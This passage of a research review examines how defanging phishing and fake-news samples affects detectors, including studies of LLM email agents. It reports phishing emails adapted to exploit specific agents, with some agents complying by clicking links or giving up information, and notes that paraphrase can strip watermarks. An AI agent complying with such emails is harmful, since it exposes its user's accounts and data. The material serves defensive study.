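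The reversal does not always occur. When Yermilov and colleagues classified whole documents, surrogates did slightly better than placeholders, and the English results of Riabi and colleagues also favour surrogates. In both studies the model trained on the altered text, whereas the section classifier trained only on unaltered text. For defanged phishing, the choice probably matters most when nobody can retrain the detector, and the better option then depends on how the detector works. One that looks for a company name needs a surrogate, while one that judges the tone of the whole message may work better with a neutral token.

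### Replacing too much

All these methods depend on finding the right words to replace, and mistakes in finding them can matter more than the form of the replacement. Maier and colleagues combined fifteen detection programs using either a permissive rule, which replaced anything that at least one program had marked, or a precise rule, which required eight to agree. Switching from the permissive rule to the precise one raised agreement on names from 0.478 to 0.898 in the court judgments and from 0.330 to 0.754 in the emails.

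Email was particularly difficult. The combination of thirteen programs recommended for privacy caught 99% of personal names in the Enron messages, but it also altered 38% of the ordinary words. Someone who defangs thousands of samples with software might do similar damage, though someone who edits a dozen by hand will not. If a detector trained on the altered samples then performed poorly, the changes to ordinary words could be the cause, so the result would be little evidence that replacing names is harmful in itself.

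Software can also replace names inconsistently. In the Enron emails, 17% of the organisation surrogates stood for more than one organisation, and 49% of organisations received different surrogates in different messages. The system based each surrogate on the written form of the name, so "Tarnwick" and "Tarnwick Parcels" would become two unrelated firms. In a phishing sample, this could create a mismatch between sender and company that wasn't in the original, or remove the link between emails from the same campaign.

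### A fake-news study that measured similarity

*FNDEX* (Sallami and Aïmeur, 2024) describes a system that detects fake news and the exposure of private information, and replaces personal details with placeholders such as FULL_NAME. Its best fake-news model was 99.65% accurate on a public collection of articles. The system classifies each article before anonymising it, so this result is for unaltered text and leaves open whether altered fake news can still train a detector.

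Sallami and Aïmeur measured how closely the altered text resembled the original. Cosine similarity was 0.849, a measure of shared meaning gave 0.950, and BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, gave 0.84. They concluded that placeholders balance privacy and usefulness well, but they never ran the fake-news detector on the anonymised articles or trained one on them. High similarity does not show that a detector would work equally well on the altered text, since swapping a single link changed the classification in the naive Bayes example.

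Their rule for finding names matches any two neighbouring words that each begin with a capital letter, so "White House" would become FULL_NAME. In a false political story, that could remove the subject of the claim.

### Phishing and scam messages

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that masked links, brands or names in phishing or scam messages and compared a detector retrained on the masked messages with one trained on the originals. That experiment would provide the most direct evidence, and the privacy studies are only a partial substitute. They mostly replace the names of private people, which are often incidental to the task, and tend to keep famous names. A person defanging a phishing email often wants to remove the famous name and the link, which contain the false claim.

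In the closest phishing study, *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) gave every detector the same emails, redacted for privacy, with placeholders for personal names, phone numbers, dates and account numbers. They kept brand names, sender domains and most of each web address because these help to reveal phishing. When the training and test emails came from the same older collections, three conventional classifiers caught 99.9% of the phishing, with false alarms on about 1% of legitimate mail. On a newer collection, they caught between 86% and 94%, with a similar rate of false alarms.

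Detectors can evidently work well without personal names, at least when names are replaced in the same way in both classes and in the incoming mail. But Hakim and colleagues ran no detector on unredacted emails, so the placeholders' effect on detection remains unknown. A small audit is slightly reassuring. In 28 emails, 23% of the 155 placeholders hid a harmless word, but the annotator, who was one of the researchers, thought none of these made the email harder to judge. The researchers also told the language models in their comparison not to treat placeholders as suspicious, which isn't possible with a conventional classifier because it doesn't take instructions.

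Meguro and Chong (2025), in *AdaPhish*, made a similar choice for a platform where organisations share phishing emails. A language model replaces people and companies with tokens such as [Person 1] and [Company 1], but keeps terms like "HR" and "Microsoft" to help detection. Their best detector classified 98.41% of 4,096 test emails correctly. They did not compare its performance with and without the replacement, so their decision to keep well-known names is reasonable but untested.

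A result in *PiMRef* (2025) suggests how much names can matter. Its detector checks whether the sender is who the email claims. When the researchers switched off its ability to check identities inside the recipient's own organisation, leaving only outside brands, recall on a set of phishing emails fell by roughly 30%. Replacing a colleague's name or an internal department with [NAME] would deprive this kind of detector of the same evidence. However, the researchers did not alter the emails, and a model retrained on masked emails might recover some of the lost recall by using their wording.

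## Experiments that train on altered or synthetic messages and test on real ones

The missing phishing experiment would train a detector on altered emails and test it on unaltered ones. A 2018 contest came close, altering its emails much as someone defanging them would, but it altered the test emails too. More recent studies also come close by testing on real email, but a language model wrote their training messages, so any effect of changed names or links is mixed with the effect of a model having written the text.

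### A contest with one link token

In *Anti-Phishing Pilot at ACM IWSPA 2018*, Moraes, Baki and Verma (2018) describe a contest they organised for builders of phishing detectors, which nine teams entered. The legitimate emails came from leaked archives, such as those of Sony and the Democratic National Committee, and from two older public collections. The phishing emails came from university IT departments, the public Nazario corpus, and a program that assembled messages using a hand-written grammar. About one email in ten was phishing.

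The organisers replaced every web address in both classes with the same link token, for reasons unrelated to misuse. The IT departments had already removed the phishing links from their emails, the links in the Nazario corpus led to dead websites, and the addresses in the legitimate emails would have revealed which archive each email came from. Moraes and colleagues considered inserting live phishing addresses from PhishTank, a public list, but worried that classifiers would learn some quirk of those addresses, or that contestants would notice and exploit it.

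They also normalised domain names, signatures and the names of organisations, universities and recipients to further hide the sources. Before releasing the data, they ran a logistic regression classifier on it to check how hard the task was, which is similar to the crude-classifier test suggested earlier for finding shortcuts.

In the first of two tasks, the teams had only the body of each email. The best F1 was 0.835, compared with about 0.20 for flagging every email, so the altered text evidently still contained a lot of useful evidence. The task was not easy, though. The fourth-placed team scored 0.638, and another team's detector labelled every email legitimate.

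The second task added the headers, the technical lines that record an email's sender and route, and the best F1 rose to 0.968. The two tasks used different emails, so the rise doesn't show that delivery data can make up for missing links. The organisers left out the messages from IT departments and from the grammar because they had no full headers. The only remaining source of phishing they name is the Nazario corpus. Headers often show which mailbox received an email, so a detector could have scored well by recognising the archive, as in the Android example. Moraes and colleagues were surprised by how well naive Bayes did with headers and thought the result needed closer investigation.

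The contest shows that people can build a fairly good detector from text with no real addresses and few real names. The organisers report no run on the unaltered emails, so the contest doesn't show how the alterations affected detection. It is also weak evidence of how well such a detector would work on incoming mail, where the links are real.

Replacing addresses with a token in both classes may still have left a difference between them. If an IT department had already deleted a link and left nothing in its place, there was no address to replace, so the token may have been too rare in the phishing emails. This is hard to check now, because the dataset contained fewer than a dozen emails when Pajola and colleagues looked at it for their 2025 paper.

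### Detectors transfer badly even without defanging

A detector trained on defanged or synthetic email may do badly on real email simply because the two come from different sources. Pajola and colleagues measured how large that effect can be among ordinary email collections. They trained six kinds of detector on each of eight public datasets and tested every detector on all eight, repeating this five times with different random splits. The eight datasets come from six sources, because Enron and Ling each appear in two versions. The researchers removed HTML tags and surplus spaces but did not deliberately defang the emails, most or all of which were written by people.

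The table gives F1 scores for logistic regression, using the second version of Enron and Ling. The third column shows the F1 score a detector would get by flagging every email, calculated from the share of phishing in each dataset.

| Tested on | Share phishing | Flag everything | Trained on CEAS | Trained on TREC | Trained on Chataut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS | 56% | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
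| Enron | 49% | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ling | 16% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| SpamAssassin | 29% | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| TREC | 45% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Chataut | 80% | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The detector trained on CEAS, a collection from 2008, scored 0.98 on other CEAS emails but 0.27 on Ling. On four of the five other sources, it scored below the score for flagging every email. Flagging every email would block all legitimate mail, so its higher score doesn't make it better in practice.

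The last column shows how much a high share of phishing can raise an F1 score by itself. The detector trained on Chataut, where four in five emails are phishing, scored within 0.02 of the flag-everything figure on every other dataset, so it almost certainly flagged nearly every email. Its score of 0.72 on CEAS reflects the share of phishing in CEAS and hardly any skill.

A more capable model reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. DistilBERT, a small language model that developers can train further for tasks like this one, lost 0.30 on average when trained on CEAS and tested on other datasets, compared with 0.51 for logistic regression.

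Pajola and colleagues also trained each detector on seven datasets and tested it on the eighth. The results for Enron and Ling are inflated because the other version of the same source was still in the training data. On the four remaining sources, DistilBERT scored 0.95 on TREC, 0.72 on CEAS, 0.60 on Chataut and 0.46 on SpamAssassin. A simple neural network that used word frequencies did much better, scoring from 0.89 to 0.98. Its 0.98 was on Chataut, which is surprising because it had never scored above 0.75 there when trained on a single dataset.

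Two commercial language models with no phishing training, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored at least 0.86 on every dataset except Chataut, where they scored 0.56 and 0.53. They could not have learned one dataset's quirks by being trained specifically on it, although they may have seen some of these old public emails in their general training. Pajola and colleagues suspect that some of Chataut's labels are wrong. They also point out that several of the older datasets label ordinary spam as phishing, so a detector can fail on a new dataset partly because the people who compiled it defined phishing differently.

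A fall in F1 of 0.3 or even 0.5 is therefore not unusual when researchers train a detector on one collection and test it on another. To attribute such a fall to defanging or machine authorship, they would need a comparison detector trained on real email from a different source and tested on the same messages.

### Training only on machine-written email

Al-Ajlan, Almelaifi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Phishing Email Detection Using DeepSeek-Generated Synthetic Data and DistilBERT Classification Models*, used a small open model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, to write phishing and legitimate emails about subjects such as account security, payments and deliveries. They made two sets of about 20,000 emails each, with phishing emails making up half of each set. They produced the first set by prompting the model with two examples for each subject, and the second after training the model further on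 real emails.

They then used software to find names and other identifying details in the generated emails of both classes, and replaced them with details invented by a program called Faker. The example emails in the prompts contained no organisation names. The researchers did not replace details in the original emails, which came from six older public collections. The experiment therefore trained detectors on invented names and tested them on real ones, as a developer using defanged samples would. But a language model had also written all the altered emails, so they differed from the originals in more than their names.

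The table shows DistilBERT's accuracy. In cells with two figures, the first is for the prompted set and the second is for the set written after further training.

| Training emails | Original test emails | Synthetic test emails | Original and synthetic together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.96 | 0.46 / 0.61 | 0.89 / 0.91 |
| Synthetic only | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.81 | – |
| Original and synthetic | 0.95 / 0.95 | – | 0.93 / 0.92 |

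A detector trained only on the prompted emails was right about 48% of the time on real email, no better than guessing, and the detector trained on real email was right only 46% of the time on the prompted emails. Accuracy was higher in both directions with emails from the further-trained model, presumably because that model had learned some of the style and subject matter of real messages.

The surrogates probably explain little of this gap. Surrogates did far less damage in the experiments on extremist posts and film reviews, although Faker may have removed useful details that those surrogates kept. The machine-written wording and the short list of subjects seem much more likely to be the main causes.

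Monaghan ran a similar test for a master's project, *Explainable Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Detection of Advanced Social Engineering Tactics*. Two scripts used GPT-4o to write about 100,000 emails, one for everyday office messages and the other for office messages that used fear, guilt, authority or other pressure. In early tests, every detector had a perfect F1 of 1.0 on synthetic emails it had not seen, but the best one reached only 0.58 on a public email collection.

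Monaghan suspected that the detectors had learned shortcuts. He removed links, link placeholders and tokens such as [ORG], [PHONE] and [EMAIL], deleted repeated sentences, and replaced frequently used names like "John Smith" with random ones. The final detectors still scored 1.0 on the synthetic test emails, so the placeholders cannot have been the only easy clue. The two scripts were written to generate such different kinds of message that a detector could probably tell the messages apart by subject and tone.

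In the final results, the best F1 on the public collection was 0.689, barely above the 0.684 that flagging every email would score if, as the reported figures imply, about 52% of the test emails were phishing. The runner-up, with an F1 of 0.681, caught 99% of the phishing, but only 52% of the emails it flagged were phishing, so it must have flagged nearly every email. The best detector had learned something, because its accuracy was 62%, ten points higher than flagging everything would give.

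These figures are weak evidence because Monaghan gives the same version of DistilBERT an F1 of 0.644 in one table and 0.085 in another, and no comparison run kept the placeholders in the final training data. The project is useful mainly because its public test collection appears to be the one Al-Ajlan and colleagues used, and in both studies detectors trained only on machine-written email did badly on it.

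### Adding machine-written phishing to real email

Adding synthetic samples to real training email didn't improve accuracy on real email in tests by Al-Ajlan and colleagues. Accuracy was 0.96 with original emails alone and 0.95 when they added either synthetic set. The combined data did better only than the synthetic sets by themselves, which achieved 0.48 and 0.64. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that synthetic data significantly improves phishing detection. The paper recommends that developers add synthetic samples to real email instead of relying on them entirely.

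The improvement was on test sets that included synthetic emails, where accuracy rose from 0.89 to 0.93 with the prompted set and from 0.91 to 0.92 with the other. That could matter because phishers also use language models. But the synthetic test emails came from the same model and the same list of subjects as the synthetic training emails, so the gain may not extend to phishing written with a different model. A better test would use machine-written phishing that criminals had sent.

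In their experiment, mixing tens of thousands of artificial emails with invented names into real training data barely harmed detection of real phishing, which is encouraging for people who publish synthetic samples. But the real emails outnumbered the synthetic ones, and a developer with only a few hundred real messages might see a different result.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Cyber Threats*, report a much larger benefit from a system called the Phishing Evolution Network. Llama 3.1, an open language model, writes phishing emails, and a second model tries to distinguish them from real ones. The system then keeps an email only if two trained classifiers both recognise it as phishing and it uses at least one common persuasion technique, such as an appeal to authority.

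The researchers tested three detectors on existing phishing and legitimate email, before and after training them further on the generated phishing. Accuracy rose from 0.32–0.54 to 0.88–0.91, and F1 rose from 0.42–0.57 to 0.89–0.92. The detectors also became harder to fool with small spelling changes. For the weakest detector, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 67% to 41%.

These gains are hard to interpret because the detectors were so poor at the start. An accuracy of 0.32 is worse than chance if the two classes are equally common. The classifiers that Chen and colleagues used to check the generated emails, by contrast, had F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.998 after ordinary training on phishing email. The large improvement may therefore come mostly from giving poorly trained detectors more relevant examples. The main results compare the detectors only before and after training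 on generated emails. To test whether those emails had any special value, researchers would need to train the same detectors on an equal number of additional real phishing emails.

The filtering also makes a good result on existing phishing more likely. The system discarded emails that neither classifier recognised, which would have been the most novel. It kept the machine-written phishing that most resembled the older collections, and the researchers then tested the detectors on email from such collections.

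This study does not directly test defanging, since the generated emails kept the names of real brands such as PayPal, HSBC and Microsoft. The researchers focused on generating phishing rather than legitimate email, so the machine-written messages were mostly in one class. Some of the human-written emails may also have been altered. One source was a dataset from the IWSPA workshop, and if those emails came from the 2018 contest, their links had already been replaced with tokens.

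### What gives machine-written phishing away

When a language model writes only the phishing half of a collection, its style can become a shortcut in the same way as [LINK]. Chen and colleagues trained three further detectors to tell their generated phishing from existing phishing, and all three reached an accuracy of 0.99. When three of the researchers labelled 500 phishing emails, half of them generated, they mistook about 75% of the generated ones for human work. A synthetic collection can therefore seem convincing to an editor and still contain a shortcut.

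The generated and existing phishing emails differ partly in how they persuade. Just over half of the generated emails used five persuasion techniques at once, compared with about 7% of the existing ones. The existing emails relied on blunt words such as "urgent" and "immediately", while the generated ones used milder wording and gave more detail about departments and services. Even if every link and brand in its training data were real, a detector trained only on the generated emails could learn to expect an elaborate message and miss a crude two-line demand.

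A similar difference appeared in the 2018 contest, which used much older technology. A grammar-based program generated messages that imitated emails from the Nazario corpus, and the teams' detectors caught them significantly more often than phishing written by people. Adding synthetic messages to a test set can therefore make a detector look better than it is, even when those messages imitate real ones.

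The most obvious shortcut for a detector is to treat machine authorship as a sign of phishing. A developer can remove this shortcut by using the same model to write or rephrase the legitimate emails. Monaghan used machine-written messages in both classes, as did Al-Ajlan and colleagues, but their detectors still failed on real mail because the whole training collection differed from the test mail.

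Separating the effects of authorship and alteration would take four training sets of equal size, all tested on the same untouched email:

- real emails, unaltered
- the same real emails, defanged
- machine-written emails with realistic links, names and brands
- the same machine-written emails, defanged

The difference between the first two scores would show how much defanging real samples hurts detection, and the difference between the last two would show the same for synthetic samples. The two amounts could easily differ. Swapping PayPal for an invented company might remove valuable evidence from a real email but make little difference to a machine-written one whose style already makes it easy to detect. Al-Ajlan and colleagues tested something like the first and last of these sets, so their results combine the effect of defanging with that of using synthetic messages. The 2018 contest used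 mainly the second set, but had no unaltered test emails.

The realistic machine-written set would be the most dangerous to publish, although researchers could run the experiment privately and release only the scores.

### The same problem in false news

Su, Cardie and Nakov found a similar result for disinformation in 2023. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, they varied how much of the training news a language model had written. Detectors trained only on human-written articles, true and false, also recognised machine-written false news well. Detectors trained on machine-written articles did much worse on false news written by people. Synthetic false stories are therefore a poor replacement for real ones, even though they may seem safer to share.

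A second paper from that year, *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, by Su, Zhuo and colleagues, found that existing detectors tended to label machine-written text false even when it was true, and were more likely to miss falsehoods written by humans. This suggests that the detectors were treating machine-written style as a sign of falsehood. The researchers reduced the bias by adding language-model paraphrases of true articles to the training data. Putting [LINK] in legitimate emails as well as phishing emails serves the same purpose.

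Machine-written training data works better when it stays close to human writing. For *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, Huang and colleagues (2023) took genuine news articles and used a language model to replace an important sentence in each with a false one. They also added techniques that human propagandists use, including loaded language and appeals to authority. Detectors trained on these articles scored about 4 to 8 F1 points higher on two collections of human-written disinformation than detectors trained on earlier kinds of generated news.

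In this design, the true and false articles share most of their text, so a detector cannot as easily separate them by topic or general style. Someone making synthetic phishing could similarly start with a genuine parcel notice and change only the request and the link. The sample would then keep the layout and tone of real mail, which the prompted DeepSeek emails apparently lacked.

None of the three studies tested defanging, since they did not compare false stories about real people with the same stories about invented ones. An invented minister would probably cause the same problem for a fact-checking detector as Fennick Post does for a detector that uses a brand list. The studies also used language models that are now several generations old, so the gap between machine-written and human-written news may have changed.

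## Altered messages as test material

People use test scores to decide which detector to trust, and an altered test item can make a score too high or too low. The [LINK] in the parcel email may make the fake easier to detect if the detector associates such placeholders with altered scams. It may also make the fake impossible to identify if the original address was all that distinguished it from a genuine notice.

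The second problem limits the score a detector can reach. Suppose a test holds 100 phishing and 100 legitimate emails, and 40 of each are parcel notices that differ only in their links. If an editor replaces every link with [LINK], the 40 fake notices become identical to the 40 genuine ones, so a detector that relies on the text has to treat all 80 alike. Assume it classifies every other email correctly. If it flags the 80 notices, its recall is 1.00, its precision is 100/140, or 0.71, and its F1 is 0.83. If it lets them through, its recall is 0.60, its precision is 1.00 and its F1 is 0.75. Its F1 therefore cannot exceed 0.83, and someone unaware of this limit would think the detector mediocre.

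Real collections rarely contain such perfectly matched messages, and testing on a collection without them can make it look as if removing links does no harm. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) replaced web addresses, email addresses and phone numbers in every message, legitimate or not, and deleted all other numbers. In their worked example, a fake payment notice loses its web address and the sum of money but still names Expedia and Regions bank. On 22,458 legitimate and 4,491 phishing emails, all later than the training emails from the same class, their best F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.29 for flagging every email as phishing.

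But the legitimate emails were all internal mail from the energy company Enron, written in 2001 and 2002, while the phishing dated from 2015 onwards. A detector could do well by recognising office talk, because there were no genuine bank or parcel notices that it might mistake for phishing. Kulal and colleagues compared two ways of preparing the text, but both replaced the links. The comparison therefore measures the effect of correcting spelling and splitting run-together words, and can't be used to estimate how much the original links would have helped the detector.

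### Harder phishing, or only different text?

Pajola and colleagues built a newer test set, E-PhishLLM, from surrogates. Its recipients are invented, so it exposes nobody's mailbox. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, invent 360 companies in Britain, the United States, Italy and Germany, and five employees for each, with job titles, current projects and hobbies. The model then wrote five legitimate and five phishing emails to each employee. After the researchers removed malformed output, 16,616 emails remained, about 69% of them in English.

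One published example is addressed to Marco Bianchi, a junior project coordinator at an invented robotics firm in Modena. The firm's supposed head of IT urgently asks him, in Italian, to check his login details at «link». In the legitimate example, someone asks Marco when he is free for a video call, and the email contains no link or placeholder. Two emails don't establish a pattern, but it would be worth counting how often the placeholder appears in each class before using the dataset as a test, which anyone with the dataset could do.

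The placeholder may not have been a deliberate precaution. For another dataset, described in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, researchers asked three language models to supply plausible web addresses for old emails that lacked them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2-Chat often wrote text such as "[insert link here]" instead. A machine-written collection can therefore end up partly and unevenly defanged by accident.

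Pajola and colleagues tested their detectors on the 11,502 English emails, of which 5,996 are phishing. Flagging every email as phishing would give an F1 of 0.69. When they trained six kinds of detector on all eight older datasets together, none scored above 0.75. Training on one dataset at a time gave F1 scores from 0 to 0.73. All six detectors trained on the Chataut dataset scored between 0.69 and 0.71, so they were probably flagging nearly every email, as they did on the older test sets.

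Language models with no special phishing training did much better. Twelve of the fourteen tested scored at least 0.8, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about 0.95. The weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored about 0.7.

Replacing the links did not make the emails impossible to judge, since a detector still reached 0.95, so the low scores must have another explanation. It is less clear whether the language models relied on what the emails requested or on the placeholder, which they can recognise as a stand-in far more easily than a word-counting classifier can.

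The trained detectors seem to have failed more because the text was unfamiliar than because the deception was subtle. The naive Bayes classifier trained on the CEAS collection scored zero, catching none of the phishing, and it had done almost as badly on some of the older, human-written datasets. Clever persuasion should fool a detector only some of the time, so one that misses everything has probably learned a vocabulary that the new emails don't use. Machine-written phishing can also be easy to catch for a detector that has seen some before. The detectors that Monaghan and Al-Ajlan and colleagues trained on synthetic email did well on similar synthetic email.

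A direct check would be to train a detector on part of E-PhishLLM and test it on the rest. A score near 1.0 would mean that the phishing was only different, not harder to detect, at least for that detector. Pajola and colleagues used the dataset only for testing, because test emails should be newer than training emails. The legitimate emails are machine-written too, so some of the low F1 scores may come from false alarms on polite notes about meetings rather than from missed phishing. Looking at precision and recall separately would help distinguish the two.

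The researchers also tested quality by asking thirty people to rate phishing emails. They recruited people with some background in cybersecurity, although 23% reported no experience in it. Each person rated twenty emails from 1 to 5 for how convincing, well written and realistic they were. Five of the twenty came from E-PhishLLM and five from each of three older collections. Three people rated each set, so the study covered 200 emails.

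| Source of the phishing emails | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| E-PhishLLM | 3.41 | 1.2 |
| Nazario | 2.65 | 1.3 |
| SpamAssassin | 1.57 | 1.0 |
| Enron | 1.45 | 0.9 |

The gap between E-PhishLLM and the bottom two is large, but those are old collections in which much of the "phishing" is ordinary spam. Nazario is a fairer comparison because its emails are more recent, and the gap there is 0.76 of a point. The raters also knew that every email was phishing and judged how good a fake it was, so their ratings don't show whether they would have spotted it in an inbox. Since one rating covered both writing quality and realism, GPT-4o-mini's good grammar could account for much of the difference. The study didn't compare emails with and without placeholders or invented companies, so it doesn't show whether those made the phishing more or less convincing.

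### Email agents and emails that cannot hurt anyone

An email agent is a language model that reads someone's inbox and decides what to do with each message, so a test can record how it responds to a message as well as how it classifies it. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave agents the sender, subject, text and links of an email and asked them to pick an action and draft a reply where needed. They counted reporting, archiving, ignoring or unsubscribing as detection, and clicking a link, providing information or drafting an unsafe reply as compliance.

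Every new email in the benchmark is defanged. The organisations and people are fictional, the links don't work, and any passwords or access keys are obvious fakes. The researchers sent nothing to a real mailbox.

Six agents detected every phishing email in a sample from the old public collections and complied with none. Their results differed on new emails adapted to exploit their weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 5 still detected all of them, whichever agent they had been adapted to. Qwen3.7-Plus detected none of the roughly dozen phishing emails adapted to it and complied with 83% of them.

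The defanging cannot explain that collapse. Before the adaptation, Qwen3.7-Plus had detected about 92% of phishing emails that the same language model had written under the same rules, with fictional firms and fake secrets. Both sets of emails were machine-written and altered in the same way, but their content differed. Most studies of synthetic phishing have a weaker control. The size of the fall is less certain, because the figures for adapted emails are each agent's worst result from repeated attempts, which partly reflects chance.

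Tan and colleagues avoided that problem in a further test on nine agents that had played no part in the adaptation. Each agent received the same batches of twenty emails. The table gives the results for one batch, converted from percentages to counts. Judging by the reported rates, eleven of its emails were phishing and nine harmless.

| Agent | Phishing detected (of 11) | Phishing complied with (of 11) |
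|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen-Max | 0 | 10 |

Four of the nine agents detected under 10% of the phishing emails and complied with over 45% of them. With only eleven emails, "under 10%" means at most one. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 38% for one success in eleven, and about 21% to 72% for five in eleven. The choice of batch can also matter a lot, since GPT-5-mini's detection rate ranged from 9% to 67% over seven batches. The other three weak agents never detected more than 27%, so the division between strong and weak agents is more reliable than any single percentage.

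The strong agents' high detection rates are also weak evidence that they recognised the phishing. Archiving counts as detection, and the five strong agents also took one of the four "safe" actions on seven to nine of the nine harmless emails. Claude Opus 4.8 did so with all twenty emails in the batch, which gave it an F1 of 0.71, the score for flagging everything. This needn't be a mistake, since archiving a harmless project update may be sensible. The compliance figures are more informative, because an agent that never hands over a password has protected its user whether or not it recognised the phishing.

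Invented details could have distorted the results in either direction. An agent that noticed the fake keys might have concluded that it was in a test and become more careful, or decided that nothing was at stake and gone along with the request. Tan and colleagues had no matching emails with real organisations and working links for comparison. The researchers withhold the original emails, so outsiders can't check them for giveaways. The agents chose actions without carrying them out, so compliance in this test shows only a willingness to do something harmful.

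The older emails differ from the new ones in age, subject and authorship, and some may have been in the agents' training data, so the two sets are hard to compare. A perfect score on the older emails shows that an agent can handle old public phishing, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle current attacks, and it doesn't show that defanged emails are generally harder.

### Putting real addresses back

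*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps the malicious links that defanging usually removes. Litvak collected 1,000 malicious web addresses from PhishTank and a similar public list, OpenPhish, and had a Gemini model write an email around each. The test also included 1,000 legitimate synthetic emails. Eleven language models then decided whether to proceed with the link in each email, under ten different sets of standing instructions.

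Because the text contained real addresses, the models could examine them. When Litvak told GPT-4o-mini to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain, it blocked 93.7% of the phishing emails and only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. With six more general instructions, it had blocked an average of 32.8% of the phishing emails.

Much of that success came from the legitimate half of the test, where the two domains matched in 98.4% of emails. In ordinary mail they often differ, because people send links to shared documents, meeting software and newsletters hosted elsewhere. Litvak wrote 100 more legitimate emails in which the domains differed, and GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them. Grok 4.1 Fast, which had blocked 1.1% of the original legitimate emails under the same instruction, blocked 89%. In 73 of the phishing emails the sender and link domains matched, and GPT-4o-mini's recall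 on those fell to 30.1%.

The shortcut here came from how the synthetic legitimate emails paired senders with links, and using real malicious addresses did not prevent it. An editor who replaces addresses with surrogates could easily create the same shortcut by losing track of which links matched their senders in the legitimate emails.

In Litvak's results, GPT-4o-mini let through anywhere from under 1% to 97% of the phishing when only its standing instructions changed. Tan and colleagues gave all their agents the same inbox-assistant instruction, so a different one might have changed the ranking of the language models reported above. A test of defanged samples needs to use the same instructions for altered and original emails, or the effect of the instructions could hide that of the placeholder.

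Real addresses are also needed to test detectors that look up outside information. Litvak retested ten especially difficult phishing emails with instructions that warned the models about matching domains, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed nine. Litvak concluded that detectors need outside information for such cases, such as a domain's registration date. Invented domains like Fennick Post's have no such records, so defanged emails can't test detectors that look them up, only how well a model judges the email itself. Even real addresses are useful for this only briefly, since phishing sites often disappear within hours.

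### The same emails with and without technical details

PhishFuzzer, the dataset described in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, comes closest here to a controlled test of how missing evidence affects classification. It contains 3,300 real emails, labelled phishing, spam or valid, and six variants of each written by a language model, for a total of 23,100 emails. Two models classified every email twice, once from the subject and text alone and once with the sender, web addresses and attachment names added.

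| Model | Information given | F1, phishing | F1, spam | Average F1 over three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Subject and text | 0.893 | 0.387 | 0.655 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | With technical details | 0.917 | 0.310 | 0.636 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Subject and text | 0.939 | 0.428 | 0.694 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | With technical details | 0.958 | 0.383 | 0.685 |

The technical details improved phishing detection by about 0.02. With them, Qwen mislabelled 882 phishing emails as valid, down from 1,190 without them, and Gemini mislabelled 215 valid emails as phishing, down from 398. But both models more often mislabelled spam as valid, and their average score over the three classes fell. Whether removing the details helps or hurts therefore depends on which mistakes the tester counts, and a test with only two classes would have missed the decline in spam recognition.

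The 0.02 gain isn't a reliable estimate of what a detector loses when an editor removes links from real phishing emails, because most of the technical details were synthetic. The researchers had a language model fill the gaps under a rule that allowed phishing emails only lookalike or invented domains, while spam and valid emails could use a company's official one. The addresses therefore contained a clue to the correct label, which may have inflated the gain for phishing. The rule may also help explain the trouble with spam, since an official domain makes an unwanted advertisement look respectable. The measured gain could also be too low, because some of the original emails had web addresses in their text, and the version without technical details may not have hidden them all.

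Three of the six variants of each email name well-known organisations and the other three name invented ones, which allows a comparison that this subject badly needs. The researchers don't report separate scores for the two groups, but the dataset is public, so anyone could calculate them. The scores would need careful interpretation, because only the phishing emails that name a well-known company can imitate a genuine domain.

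## Studies of visible labels and watermarks

Unlike a placeholder or a surrogate, a marker can leave the whole message in place. It can still make the sample less useful for training and teaching if detectors and people respond to the mark instead of the message, and its protection against misuse depends on the mark staying attached.

| Mark | Who can see it | If someone copies the wording | If someone paraphrases the wording |
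|---|---|---|---|
| Label or overlay | Any reader | Stays only if they copy the label too | Stays only if they keep the label |
| Email header or file metadata | Software, or a reader who looks for it | Lost | Lost |
| Identifying string in a dataset's files | Software that searches for the string | Lost unless the string is inside the message | Usually lost |
| Statistical watermark | Software with the secret key | Stays | Weakens or disappears |

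An identifying string is a unique sequence of characters that a publisher puts in every file of a dataset so that developers can find those files and exclude them from their training data. It works only if developers search for it.

Where each mark sits explains most of the table. A header is part of the email but not of its text, so it is lost when someone pastes the text into a new email. Similarly, Anthropic warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that the signed metadata its Claude models attach to image files can disappear when someone screenshots the image or re-saves the file. The statistical watermark is the exception because it lies in the choice of words.

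### How a green list works

A language model writes one token at a time, after scoring every token in its vocabulary. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a watermark that raises some of those scores slightly. At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudo-random fraction g of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the program raises the score of every token on it. The list changes from step to step, so no word is favoured throughout. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

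Ordinary text of T tokens should contain about gT green ones by chance. If it contains G, the detector calculates how many standard deviations G lies above that figure:

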